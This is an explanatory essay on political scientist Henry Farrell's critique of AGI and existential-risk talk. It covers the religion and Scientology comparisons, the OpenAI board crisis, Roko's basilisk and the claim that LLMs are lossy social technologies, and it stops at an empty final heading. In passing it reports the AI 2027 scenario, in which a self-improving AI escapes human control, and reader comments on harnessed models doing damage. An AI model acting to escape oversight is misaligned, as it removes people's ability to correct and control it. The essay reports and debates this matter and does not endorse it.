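# Henry Farrell's criticism of AGI and existential-risk talk in Programmable Mutter

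## Farrell, his newsletter and the debate over AGI

Henry Farrell is a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University and the author of Programmable Mutter, a newsletter about technology and politics. Since 2023 he has used it, along with several magazines and journals, to criticise how Silicon Valley and Washington talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. He argues that this talk comes out of science fiction, misdescribes the present technology, and draws attention away from who gains and who loses as AI spreads. It matters a good deal whether he is right, because some of the people he criticises think AI could kill everyone.

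### Farrell and his co-authors

Farrell came to AI from outside computer science. His *About & CV* page lists his subjects as democracy and information, international political economy, and the security consequences of economic networks. His best-known book, *Underground Empire*, written with Abraham Newman, is about how the United States turned the networks underlying world trade and finance into a means of coercion, which the two call "weaponized interdependence". Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, gives as the standard example the American use of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments.

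He also studies how markets and states handle information. A price reduces what thousands of buyers and sellers know to one number, and an official category does something similar for a government. Both discard most of the detail. Farrell sees language models as another example, and he and his main co-author call them a "social technology". He is also a keen reader of science fiction. He ends his CV by describing himself as "a minor hanger-on" when the New Weird movement in fiction began, and he enjoys some of the novels whose ideas he thinks have misled people in AI.

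Farrell's main co-author is Cosma Shalizi, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Shalizi describes himself as a statistician who has contributed nothing to the scholarship on AI or on intellectual tradition. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, studies how children learn, and James Evans, a sociologist at Chicago, studies how knowledge grows. Farrell and these three co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the most formal statement of their shared position.

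### LLMs, agents and AGI

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a statistical model of text. Engineers split an enormous body of writing into short pieces, called tokens, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Each error leads to a small correction of the model's internal numbers, and after many corrections the predictions become good. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training makes it answer a question instead of just continuing it. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, calls LLMs "summaries of the statistical relationships among words that can predict what comes next". Few people on the other side of the debate would dispute that description of the mechanism, but they disagree with him about what such a mechanism can become.

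An AI agent is an LLM joined to ordinary software. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) calls this software the "harness", which is the industry's term. The harness picks commands out of the model's text, runs them, and feeds the results back so that the model can use them in what it writes next. In mathematics, for instance, the model drafts a proof, the proof-checking language Lean accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again if the proof is rejected.

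AGI is harder to define. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions "all over the map". Some writers mean human-level intelligence, some mean better-than-human cognition in every area, some mean only the kinds of thinking that matter to the economy, and others mean a new form of superintelligent life. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Farrell's own usage varies. In Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), AGI is "merely human-level", a stage on the way to something greater. Farrell's book review *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) equates it with systems smarter than human beings.

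The choice of definition matters in practice. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, count OpenAI agents' solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the feats that have strengthened enthusiasts' faith. If "human-level intelligence" means doing the hardest intellectual work that people do, the agents qualify, since they solved the problem before mathematicians who were already working on it. They don't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because much of the work that people pay for is nursing, cooking, building and driving, and an agent that acts only by sending commands to other programs can do none of it. Oddly, the result of the charter's test also depends on the economy as well as the machine, so the same system would come closer to being AGI in a country of accountants than in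 a country of farmers.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People inside the industry take this risk seriously. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the work of making AI systems' goals agree with human ones), then wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction this decade above ten percent. Gilman thinks that number has no basis.

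### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The fear rests on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s, long before LLMs. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) quotes its central sentence. Good imagined a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would be a better designer than the people who made it and could build a successor better than itself. That successor would be an even better designer and could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

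Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better successor may still take a long time to do it, or gain very little by it. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two, so any number of redesigns fits within two years. If every redesign instead takes a year, because somebody still has to build the chips and wait for the experiments, progress continues without an explosion. The gains could also shrink from round to round, in which case even very fast redesigns might add up to little. Good's conclusion needs something like the halving case, which his premises do not establish. Farrell quotes a related objection from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying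 powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design cannot remove them.

In a 1993 essay, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's loop and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." He thought the climb from slightly above human intelligence to far above it might take a few hours. He called this moment the Singularity, a term from the physics of black holes, where it marks the place at which ordinary predictions break down. Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, explains that nobody can likewise predict the future of the species past the historical Singularity. Vinge popularised the term but probably did not coin it. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, traces it to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw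 Ulam and John von Neumann.

Vinge also argued that a machine of this sort would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This claim about control is separate from his claim about speed. A machine could in principle improve itself in an afternoon and stay obedient, or escape human control over fifty years without an intelligence explosion. The usual argument for existential risk combines the two claims, holding that the machine would quickly get beyond people's reach and have different goals from theirs.

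The thirty-year period in Vinge's prediction ended in 2023. The best-known recent successor to his argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, companies use AI to speed up AI research, and the feedback loop takes a few years instead of a few hours. Farrell thinks *AI 2027* rests on the idea of the Singularity, although the text never mentions it.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists

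The people who organised around these ideas want different things. The rationalists, the movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, set out to reason better using game theory and Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Their practical aim became finding ways to keep a smarter-than-human AI in line with human interests. Farrell says Yudkowsky started out hopeful about this and became steadily less so.

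Effective altruists want to do the most good they can with limited resources. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) describes them as seeking the highest expected value, meaning the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability, across causes that include pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They began with things like mosquito nets. Then some of their leading philosophers, including Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, argued for valuing future lives as much as present ones, a view called longtermism. If a quadrillion people might one day live, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a billion lives in expectation, which is more than mosquito nets could ever save. Anyone who distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers will reject this argument.

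Effective accelerationists, or e/acc, want AI built as fast as possible. Their name is a jab at the effective altruists, about whom Farrell has written much more. His *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026) connects the movement to Nick Land, a philosopher of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right, and calls the consequences of Land's arguments pernicious. The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent sympathiser, represents the movement's cheerful side. Farrell and Shalizi quote him calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

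Farrell is hostile to all three groups and often mocks them, but he makes some concessions. He thinks most people who work on existential risk probably don't hold the full set of rationalist beliefs, and in the 2025 book review he calls the wider community "very far from stupid" and mostly no more hypocritical than anyone else. He gives the community so much attention because, by his account, rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, thinking it was growing careless about the danger.

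### The essays, June 2023 to November 2026

Several of the newsletter's main pieces appeared somewhere else first, or accompany something that did.

- June 2023: Farrell and Shalizi, in the *Economist*, compare LLMs to shoggoths, the rebellious artificial servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. The longer newsletter version is *Shoggoths amongst us*.
- November 2023: *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* appears on Crooked Timber, the academic blog Farrell co-founded, days after OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman.
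- December 2023: Farrell (2023), in *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism*, continues the comparison with religion, in the *Economist*.
- March 2025: the four-author article appears in *Science*.
- 2025: Farrell, in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, links forecasts of AGI to DOGE, Elon Musk's drive to cut back the federal administration. This is a newsletter post.
- June 2025: *Lawfare* runs *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. The newsletter reprints it in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*.
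- 2025: *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a newsletter post, grows out of a lecture to Italian political scientists.
- May 2026: the Knight First Amendment Institute brings out *AI as Social Technology*, with Shalizi. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* is the newsletter's companion to it.
- October and November 2026: Shalizi and Farrell write about AI agents in the *Economist* of 28 October. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* follows a day later, and on 16 November the newsletter reprints the article as *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*.

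### Three claims about AGI

In the *Lawfare* review, Farrell sides with those who doubt that "current approaches" will produce self-improving AGI "anytime soon". This position combines at least two claims, one about how soon AGI will arrive and one about whether LLMs can lead to it. He and his co-authors make the second claim much more strongly in the Knight essay, where they call it a "category error" to treat large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own. On that view, an LLM is not the kind of thing that becomes AGI, however long one waits.

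A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone might agree that LLMs are a dead end but still expect a different design to produce AGI within five years, while someone else might think that LLMs will lead to AGI, but not until 2060.

Farrell also suspects that AGI is a confused idea and that the term names nothing definite. Lindsay's list of definitions gives this some support. If he is right, "when will AGI arrive?" has no good answer, and "not soon" is as badly formed a reply as "by 2030". But Farrell does not hold this view consistently. In the Scientology essay, he wrote that most science fiction writers, though sceptical of the Singularity, "recognize" that superhuman machine intelligence is possible, a word that implies the idea is coherent.

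Different evidence bears on each claim. A run of AI successes like the Navier–Stokes result counts most directly against the claim about timing. How it affects the claim about LLMs depends on how the agents got their results. It has little bearing on the charge of confusion, which is about what people mean by the word.

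## The essays comparing the AI-risk debate to religion

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, Farrell rejected hints of a sex scandal. He thought that "it was God, not Sex, that lay behind Altman's downfall", and that money lay behind his attempt to return.

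Farrell used "God" to mean the beliefs of the rationalists and effective altruists. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When larger models became too expensive to train, it added a profit-making arm and took a reported $13 billion from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The *New York Times* had linked two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, to the two movements, and the *Financial Times* had reported a fight over how quickly to commercialise. Farrell inferred that the two women represented the founders' original worries about AI, and that Altman had diluted those worries too much while making money.

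### The likeness to Scientology

Farrell thinks the AI safety debate, like Scientology, grew out of genre fiction by accident. L. Ron Hubbard worked out Dianetics, the first version of Scientology, with the science fiction editor John W. Campbell. In an old stock plot, people switch on the ultimate computer and ask it the ultimate question, and it answers that now there is a God. Vinge's Singularity revived this plot. Yudkowsky and his followers then added Bayes' theorem and treated the scenario as humanity's most urgent problem. Farrell describes them as bright, rather naive people reinventing theology by working out what man-made gods would do and how to restrain them.

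Farrell also considers what might have happened if Claude Shannon, who created information theory, had become a Hubbard fan before his main work was done, rather than late in life. He suggests that information scientists might now be arguing about how to clear the noise of our "engrams", the harmful mental traces that Scientologists claim to remove. Farrell thinks today's debates about AI risk rest on a similar mix of real science and "garbage ideas".

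Farrell names two places where the comparison with Scientology fails. Machine learning works, unlike the E-meter, the device Scientologists use in counselling. Belief also brings Scientology revenue, because converts buy more counselling, whereas someone who fears AI has a reason not to sell it. Bill Benzon, who had read LessWrong for about a decade, commented under the essay that the rationalists have no organisation like Scientology's hierarchy, which has power over its members. He had seen forum threads that challenged Yudkowsky's technical knowledge bluntly and courteously. Many readers associate Scientology mainly with coercion, and Farrell gives no evidence of coercion among the rationalists.

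Machine learning works, which also weakens Farrell's comparison more than he allows. One good reason to disbelieve Scientologists is that their device does nothing. The success of machine learning removes the easiest reason for dismissing people who predict a Singularity, though it doesn't prove that one is coming.

Farrell exempts most people who work on existential risk from this description, but adds that "you don't need all that many true believers to keep the machine running". He draws on an essay by Shazeda Ahmed about how the movement's assumptions became normal in AI safety. In what he calls his "jaundiced" reading, the field's funding and jobs push even doubters towards the same questions. Some of his admirers left out his exemption for most people in the field. One concluded in *What's Happening At OpenAI* (2023), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, that Silicon Valley's leaders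 "have joined a weird cult".

### Why the board acted

Later evidence does not support the idea that the board fired Altman to slow AI down. Within weeks, Toner wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's own summary, the lawyers blamed a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes.

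In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of withholding information and sometimes "outright lying to the board", which had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Much of the push also turned out to have come from the co-founder and scientist Ilya Sutskever, whom Farrell had not mentioned. In sworn testimony, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but most of the board was friendly to Altman until other directors left. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes AI risk very seriously, goes through this testimony in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* and concludes that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety". He thinks effective altruism became a scapegoat. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed it and complained of the board members' "religion". Farrell, a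 critic of Silicon Valley, had reached much the same explanation as Khosla.

These witnesses all had interests to protect. Toner would not have wanted to look like a zealot, and OpenAI had just taken Altman back. But they were on opposite sides of the dispute and still agree that it was about trust. Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" while testifying in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

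Safety was part of the dispute. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Toner's quarrel with Altman came to a head over a paper she had co-written, which praised Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. The board's job is to see that AGI benefits humanity, and it cannot do that if it can't believe the chief executive. Toner said that the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission.

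Farrell's account explains why OpenAI had a board with unusual priorities much better than it explains why the board acted that week. He was right about the outcome. He advised readers to bet on Money, and OpenAI decided to rehire Altman on the day the essay appeared. In 2024 Toner and McCauley themselves concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the profit motive.

### Doomers, accelerationists and a common source

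Three weeks later, Farrell extended the comparison from one company to the whole debate. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the newsletter version of his *Economist* essay, begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian of two centuries ago. Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the sciences. The economist Friedrich Hayek later enjoyed describing how this "religion of the engineers" split into feuding sects.

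Farrell thinks AI's engineers are splitting in the same way. Vinge had said that the future after the Singularity might be delightful or awful. The futurist Ray Kurzweil took the hopeful side, predicting that the Singularity would come in 2045 and that humans would become immortal and eventually merge into God. The accelerationists are a newer sect on that side, while the "doomers" followed Yudkowsky in fearing the outcome. Yudkowsky was hopeful at first, which supports the claim that the two sides have a common source. In 2000 he wrote that the Singularity was a good thing "and that we should help make it happen", a line quoted in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026).

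Farrell uses Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment named after the LessWrong user who proposed it, to show where rationalist reasoning can lead. In it, a godlike AI will exist one day and would prefer to have existed sooner. It can't change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to torture everyone who knew AI was possible and didn't help build it, they will help. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out the threat.

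Farrell calls Roko's basilisk a modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a doubter should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Neither argument gives any reason to expect its own god or AI rather than a different god who punishes exactly the people who obeyed the first one, or a different AI that tortures the people who built it. The basilisk argument has a further weakness, because the machine would gain nothing by torturing anybody once it exists.

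The basilisk is better evidence of how rationalists argue than of what they believe. Farrell doesn't show that many of them accepted it, and his best anecdote about it is that Musk and the musician Grimes met through a shared joke. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan says that philosophers in these movements generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes as unwelcome paradoxes and try to refute them.

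Farrell's main example from the accelerationists is Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. Farrell counts 113 uses of "we believe" and compares the text to the Nicene Creed, the ancient statement of Christian doctrine. Andreessen names "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" among the enemies of progress, and equates slowing AI with murder because he thinks it could save lives. He also lists "patron saints". The first is Based Beff Jezos, the online name of a former Google engineer who says he started effective accelerationism, a movement that calls itself a "meta-religion".

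The religious comparison is strongest for the accelerationists, who chose the religious words themselves, even if partly as a joke. The repetition of "we believe" is weaker evidence, since it is common in political manifestos. Andreessen had called the AI-risk camp a "cult" a few months before Farrell applied the word to both sides. Anyone can use that label against people who are certain about the future, so it gives little help in deciding which side is right.

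### Alchemists and Calvinists

In his 2025 review of *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker's book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future, Farrell turns from religion to alchemy. Renaissance alchemists sought the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to transmute substances, heal diseases and prolong life. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes very similar predictions about AI, saying it will transform materials science, cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. The alchemy comparison also includes a patron, which the comparison with Scientology lacked. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money on the search for the Stone, and Farrell thinks today's rulers are listening to AI's alchemists in much the same way.

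He is more generous in this review than in his 2023 essays. Becker treats the grand visions of AI as mistaken but "not inherently stupid", and Farrell agrees. He compares the believers to Max Weber's Calvinists. Weber argued that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work hard, and that the wealth they accumulated helped to start modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that the quest for eternal life may similarly have led people to build language models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive, though he adds "perhaps not".

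If he is right about Weber, a strange belief can produce something real even if the belief is false. But the alchemists were right that other elements could be turned into gold, though their method was wrong and their theory worthless. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold this way in particle accelerators, at a cost far above its value.

Farrell reprinted the review in October 2026, introducing it as an older piece to fill a busy fortnight. He added no new argument, but he did include an engraving of an alchemist's workshop, captioned as showing how backpropagation (the procedure for correcting a model's internal numbers) "actually works".

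### What the origin of a belief can show

Farrell never sets out the argument of these essays step by step. It goes roughly like this:

1. Current ideas about AGI and extinction come from science fiction, by way of a small movement that mixed it with philosophy and probability theory.
2. That movement behaves like a religion, with prophets, a day of judgment and feuding sects.
3. Its members helped to found the leading labs and build the field of AI safety, so its questions became everybody's questions.
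4. The AI that actually exists is a family of statistical techniques, about which the movement's theories say little.
5. Therefore the debate neglects the most important questions about AI.

The first step is only partly true, even by Farrell's own account. He says Vinge drew on computer science as well as other novelists, and elsewhere he quotes Good, whose argument predates the rationalist movement by decades.

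Assuming the first three steps are true, they explain why a belief spread and why people keep asking certain questions. They also affect how strongly the believers' agreement counts as evidence. If a thousand engineers took their fear of AI from the same essay and never checked it, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the essay alone. But the three steps cannot show that the fear is mistaken. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how people came to hold it.

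Farrell's parallel history of Shannon illustrates the point well. If Shannon had found information theory while thinking about Hubbard's engrams, his theorems would still be true, because anybody can check the proofs, and engrams would still be worthless, because there is no good evidence for them. Someone who looks at these reasons can judge both ideas without considering Hubbard's influence.

The conclusion about neglected questions also needs a reason of this kind. If AI really has a ten percent chance of killing everyone, a debate that concentrates on extinction is not neglecting what matters most. So the argument depends on the risk being small, or at least on the believers' theories being a poor guide to it. Only the fourth step addresses this, and Farrell mostly asserts that step in these essays.

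In November 2023, a commenter called Z thought it plausible that something smarter than people, and wanting different things, would be dangerous, and asked Farrell for his missing case against this idea, "separate from it's proponents". Farrell did not answer in the thread, but other readers did, and their exchange, unlike the comparison with Scientology, was about whether the danger is real. Alex SL argued that intelligence runs into diminishing returns, and that even a brilliant machine would have to wait months or years for the results of experiments. This is a good objection to a takeover in an afternoon, but a weaker one to a takeover that takes decades. MisterMr argued that an AI cannot want anything. SusanC replied that a language model can write a character who has wants, and that this character can do real damage if somebody connects it to the internet.

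### Replies from people who take the risk seriously

Scott Alexander, Mowshowitz and writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum do not appear to have replied directly to these three essays. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell mentions a "grumpy response" by Alexander, but it was addressed to Narayanan and Kapoor. The LessWrong post *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell* contains a member's notes on a talk by Farrell, but the talk was about a different argument.

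A reader commenting on the December essay made the most direct objection. Farrell had called Yudkowsky "self-taught" and mentioned his 660,000-word Harry Potter fan fiction. The reader called these remarks ad hominem attacks that have no bearing on whether Yudkowsky's ideas are valid. The reader is right about the ideas, though Yudkowsky's schooling would matter if he were asking people to take his word for something, and the fan fiction belongs in a history of how the movement recruited. But Farrell presents both to a general audience without presenting Yudkowsky's best argument, which makes Yudkowsky look silly.

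Ozy Brennan was answering other critics, the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, who coined "TESCREAL" as a label for seven overlapping outlooks, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls the bundle a secular religion. Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will get very strange very quickly. But Brennan argues that Republicans and Democrats share assumptions too, and nobody concludes that they share a religion. Brennan adds that an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy.

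This objection weakens Torres's argument more than Farrell's, since Farrell makes the same concession himself. Brennan's other main argument, which applies to both, is that the real disagreement is about facts. In Brennan's view, someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, whatever their philosophy, and someone who doesn't think so will worry more about climate change.

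People outside the movement share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks long before LessWrong existed, and in May 2023 both signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Farrell could reply that effective altruists' money and ideas had already shaped the field by then. That may be true, but it would better explain why there was a statement to sign than why two scientists with secure reputations signed it.

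Critics of the doomers can also challenge the arguments themselves. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) try to do this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though they complain that the AI safety community has no single standard argument to answer. They have an interest in the matter, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. But if they are right that no evidence could count against the predictions, the case for doom is weaker wherever the predictions came from.

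Farrell's December essay talks of cults but ends on a more modest claim. He grants that "many AI-risk people recognise that there are problems other than the Singularity", but complains that the Singularity's pull on their attention is hard to resist. A reader could accept that complaint and still think the risk is real.

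## The argument that language models are social technologies, not emerging minds

The essays on religion contain little about the machines themselves. Elsewhere, Farrell and his co-authors argue that a language model stores and rearranges what people have written, much as a market rearranges what buyers and sellers know, and that it is a mistake to look for a mind growing inside it. They first made this argument in 2023, when chatbots mostly talked, and they still make it in late 2026, after AI agents have solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

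### Markets and bureaucracies as older monsters

People who work on AI pass around a drawing of a shoggoth, a heap of tentacles and eyes behind a human mask with a smiley face attached. The heap represents the raw model, the mask the training that makes it sound like a person, and the smiley face the further training that rewards acceptable answers. Lovecraft's shoggoths rebelled, and the drawing suggests that LLMs might too.

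Farrell accepts the comparison of LLMs to the monsters called shoggoths, but not the suggestion that LLMs are emerging minds. He argues that people have lived among shoggoths for about two centuries: the market system, state bureaucracy and mass democracy. Each takes in more knowledge than anyone could hold and turns it into something simple enough to use. A firm that makes car batteries, for example, doesn't need to understand lithium mining, only what lithium costs. Such systems can ruin people even though they have no intentions. Farrell includes LLMs among them: "None are actually intelligent, or capable of making choices on their own behalf."

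He adds that machine-learning systems will not overthrow humanity "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have. This is less comforting than it sounds, since Farrell also cites the anthropologist James Scott on the horrific human costs of some bureaucratic schemes.

The comparison also overlooks a difference between LLMs and the older monsters, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi writes in his companion post, *On Shoggothim* (2023), that the older ones "actually run on human beings". A market stops when people stop trading, and a ministry stops when its clerks go home. An LLM needs people to write its training text and keep the computers running, but it can then produce text with nobody taking part. Clerks can also refuse an order, which has sometimes been the only check on a bad government, so anyone who fears the older monsters has some reason to fear LLMs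 more.

### What a lossy summary loses

In the *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues turned the image into an argument about "lossy" representations, meaning useful summaries from which nobody can recover the original detail. Suppose one town has two residents who earn 10 and 90, and another has two who each earn 50. The average income in both towns is 50. That is enough to work out that a ten percent income tax would raise 10 in either town, but not to tell which town has a poor resident.

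If lithium doubles in price, a battery maker has a reason to use less of it, even without knowing whether a mine has flooded or a rival is buying more. Sometimes the missing detail matters a great deal. The four authors say that central banks before 2008 watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building.

An LLM does something similar with text. When someone asks it for a cover letter, it draws on patterns in how thousands of earlier applicants opened their letters, what they boasted about and when they turned modest. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, explains why this works even for a job nobody has applied for before. The model treats different-looking contexts as similar and predicts similar words for them, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing also ignores some differences, which is one way the detail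 gets lost. On this view, the user is really dealing, through the machine, with those earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

The writer William Cullerne Bown objected that a market yields a single number, whereas an LLM can produce almost anything. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell replied that bureaucratic categories, like LLMs, serve many tasks, which seems a fair answer. A harder problem is that human memory is lossy too. A careers adviser who has read a thousand cover letters has forgotten most of the sentences in them but still has a mind. Being lossy therefore cannot show that LLMs aren't minds, and the argument needs some further difference between LLMs and minds.

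### The concession in *Science*

The authors say LLMs differ from people and other animals in what they do with information. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their ideas as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. LLMs, the authors say, just sample and generate text, and they "hallucinate" because they have no conception of truth and falsity.

Farrell and colleagues see "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities of an agent, since human brains have them. But they deny that "scaling", by which they mean using current designs with more data and computing power, will produce such a system.

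Farrell gave a fuller reason in August 2025, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* He explained "Gopnikism", his and Shalizi's name for Alison Gopnik's view. A child can drop a cup and see what happens, whereas an LLM has only other people's reports of dropped cups. Gopnik and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy therefore expect sharp limits on how usefully LLMs can innovate. This is the closest these essays come to a testable prediction, and Farrell notes that children do better than LLMs at discovering new causal relationships. In the same post, he remarked that "even Sam Altman" had started playing down AGI.

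### A Singularity two centuries old

By then, much of the public debate centered on two papers. In *AI 2027*, a self-improving AI escapes human control, perhaps by exploiting the rivalry between the United States and China. In the bad ending, robots spread through the solar system and keep some human-like creatures, bred to approve of everything they see. Narayanan and Kapoor are much calmer in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and computers, which took a long time to change how people worked, and point out that air traffic control still uses some mid-twentieth-century technology.

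Farrell rejects both in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, though he finds his own view easier to reach from the second. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor allow for great social upheaval but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what it would involve.

Farrell's alternative comes from an old blog post in which Shalizi argued that the Singularity had already happened, in the form of the Industrial Revolution. It brought unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting change in human life and "vast, inhuman" systems for processing information. Shalizi wrote that it was over by the end of 1918. Farrell drops that date and treats factories, electricity, computers and AI as stages of one continuing transformation, a "Slow Singularity". He thinks it is slow because each stage sets off a political struggle over who will benefit.

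This is useful history because it corrects the idea that nothing much happened before ChatGPT, but it is a poor reason not to worry. Farrell had used it to argue for calm in the shoggoth essay, where he wrote that people who understand it "stop worrying about the Singularity". One upheaval doesn't rule out a worse one, and the Industrial Revolution lacked what Vinge feared most, a machine that could outthink people.

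Scott Alexander's "grumpy" reply to Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doesn't affect this argument. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others, and their dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about how fast AI will change things. If Alexander is right about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much weaker, but Farrell's claim about what LLMs are could still be true.

A more direct response came from a LessWrong member who heard Farrell speak at Oxford, where he gave the Astor Lecture on AI as a social technology on 20 May 2026 (Blavatnik School of Government, 2026). The member posted notes on his Oxford talk, written from memory, and warns of a high chance of misrepresenting him. The member praises Farrell as a sharp thinker who has clearly engaged with the arguments for existential risk. The member's main complaint is that Farrell is too quick to dismiss the idea that AGI will arrive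 soon, but the member gives no argument that it will.

The notes also attribute to Farrell a reason for doubt he had picked up from a statistical physicist, that AI is a "Markov model" and so can never be an agent or produce anything new. If he did say this, it is a weak reason. In a Markov model, the next step depends only on the present state. For an LLM, that state is all the text it is working from, which can be as long as a book. An ordinary computer is Markovian in the same sense, since its next step depends only on its current memory and inputs, so the label rules out very little. Shalizi had written a year earlier that what Markov models can do "still blows my mind", and that the case for seeing language models as a cultural technology does not depend on such details.

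### Agents as storybooks

The *Economist* essay of October 2026 extends the argument to agents. Shalizi and Farrell start with the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, the stored knowledge that intelligence leaves behind. Barzun's example of intellect is the alphabet. Inventing it took a lot of intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it.

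Shalizi and Farrell compare LLMs to the illiterate singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. These singers could perform an epic for hours without having memorised it, because they built it afresh each time from a stock of heroes, phrases and situations. On this account, an LLM has learned the stock for nearly everything people have written down, including mathematics and computer programming. When engineers add a harness, the model's text can include commands that other programs carry out, and the results go into the text it produces next. Shalizi and Farrell conclude that agents are "far more than stochastic parrots and much stranger than machine gods".

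This is a bigger change than they admit. In 2025 Shalizi wrote that LLMs are not reasoning or planning systems, and that asking one to "be an agent" only produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. The new essay keeps that explanation. But once a harness carries out the commands in the text, the difference between being an agent and writing like one matters much less in practice.

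### The Navier–Stokes proof

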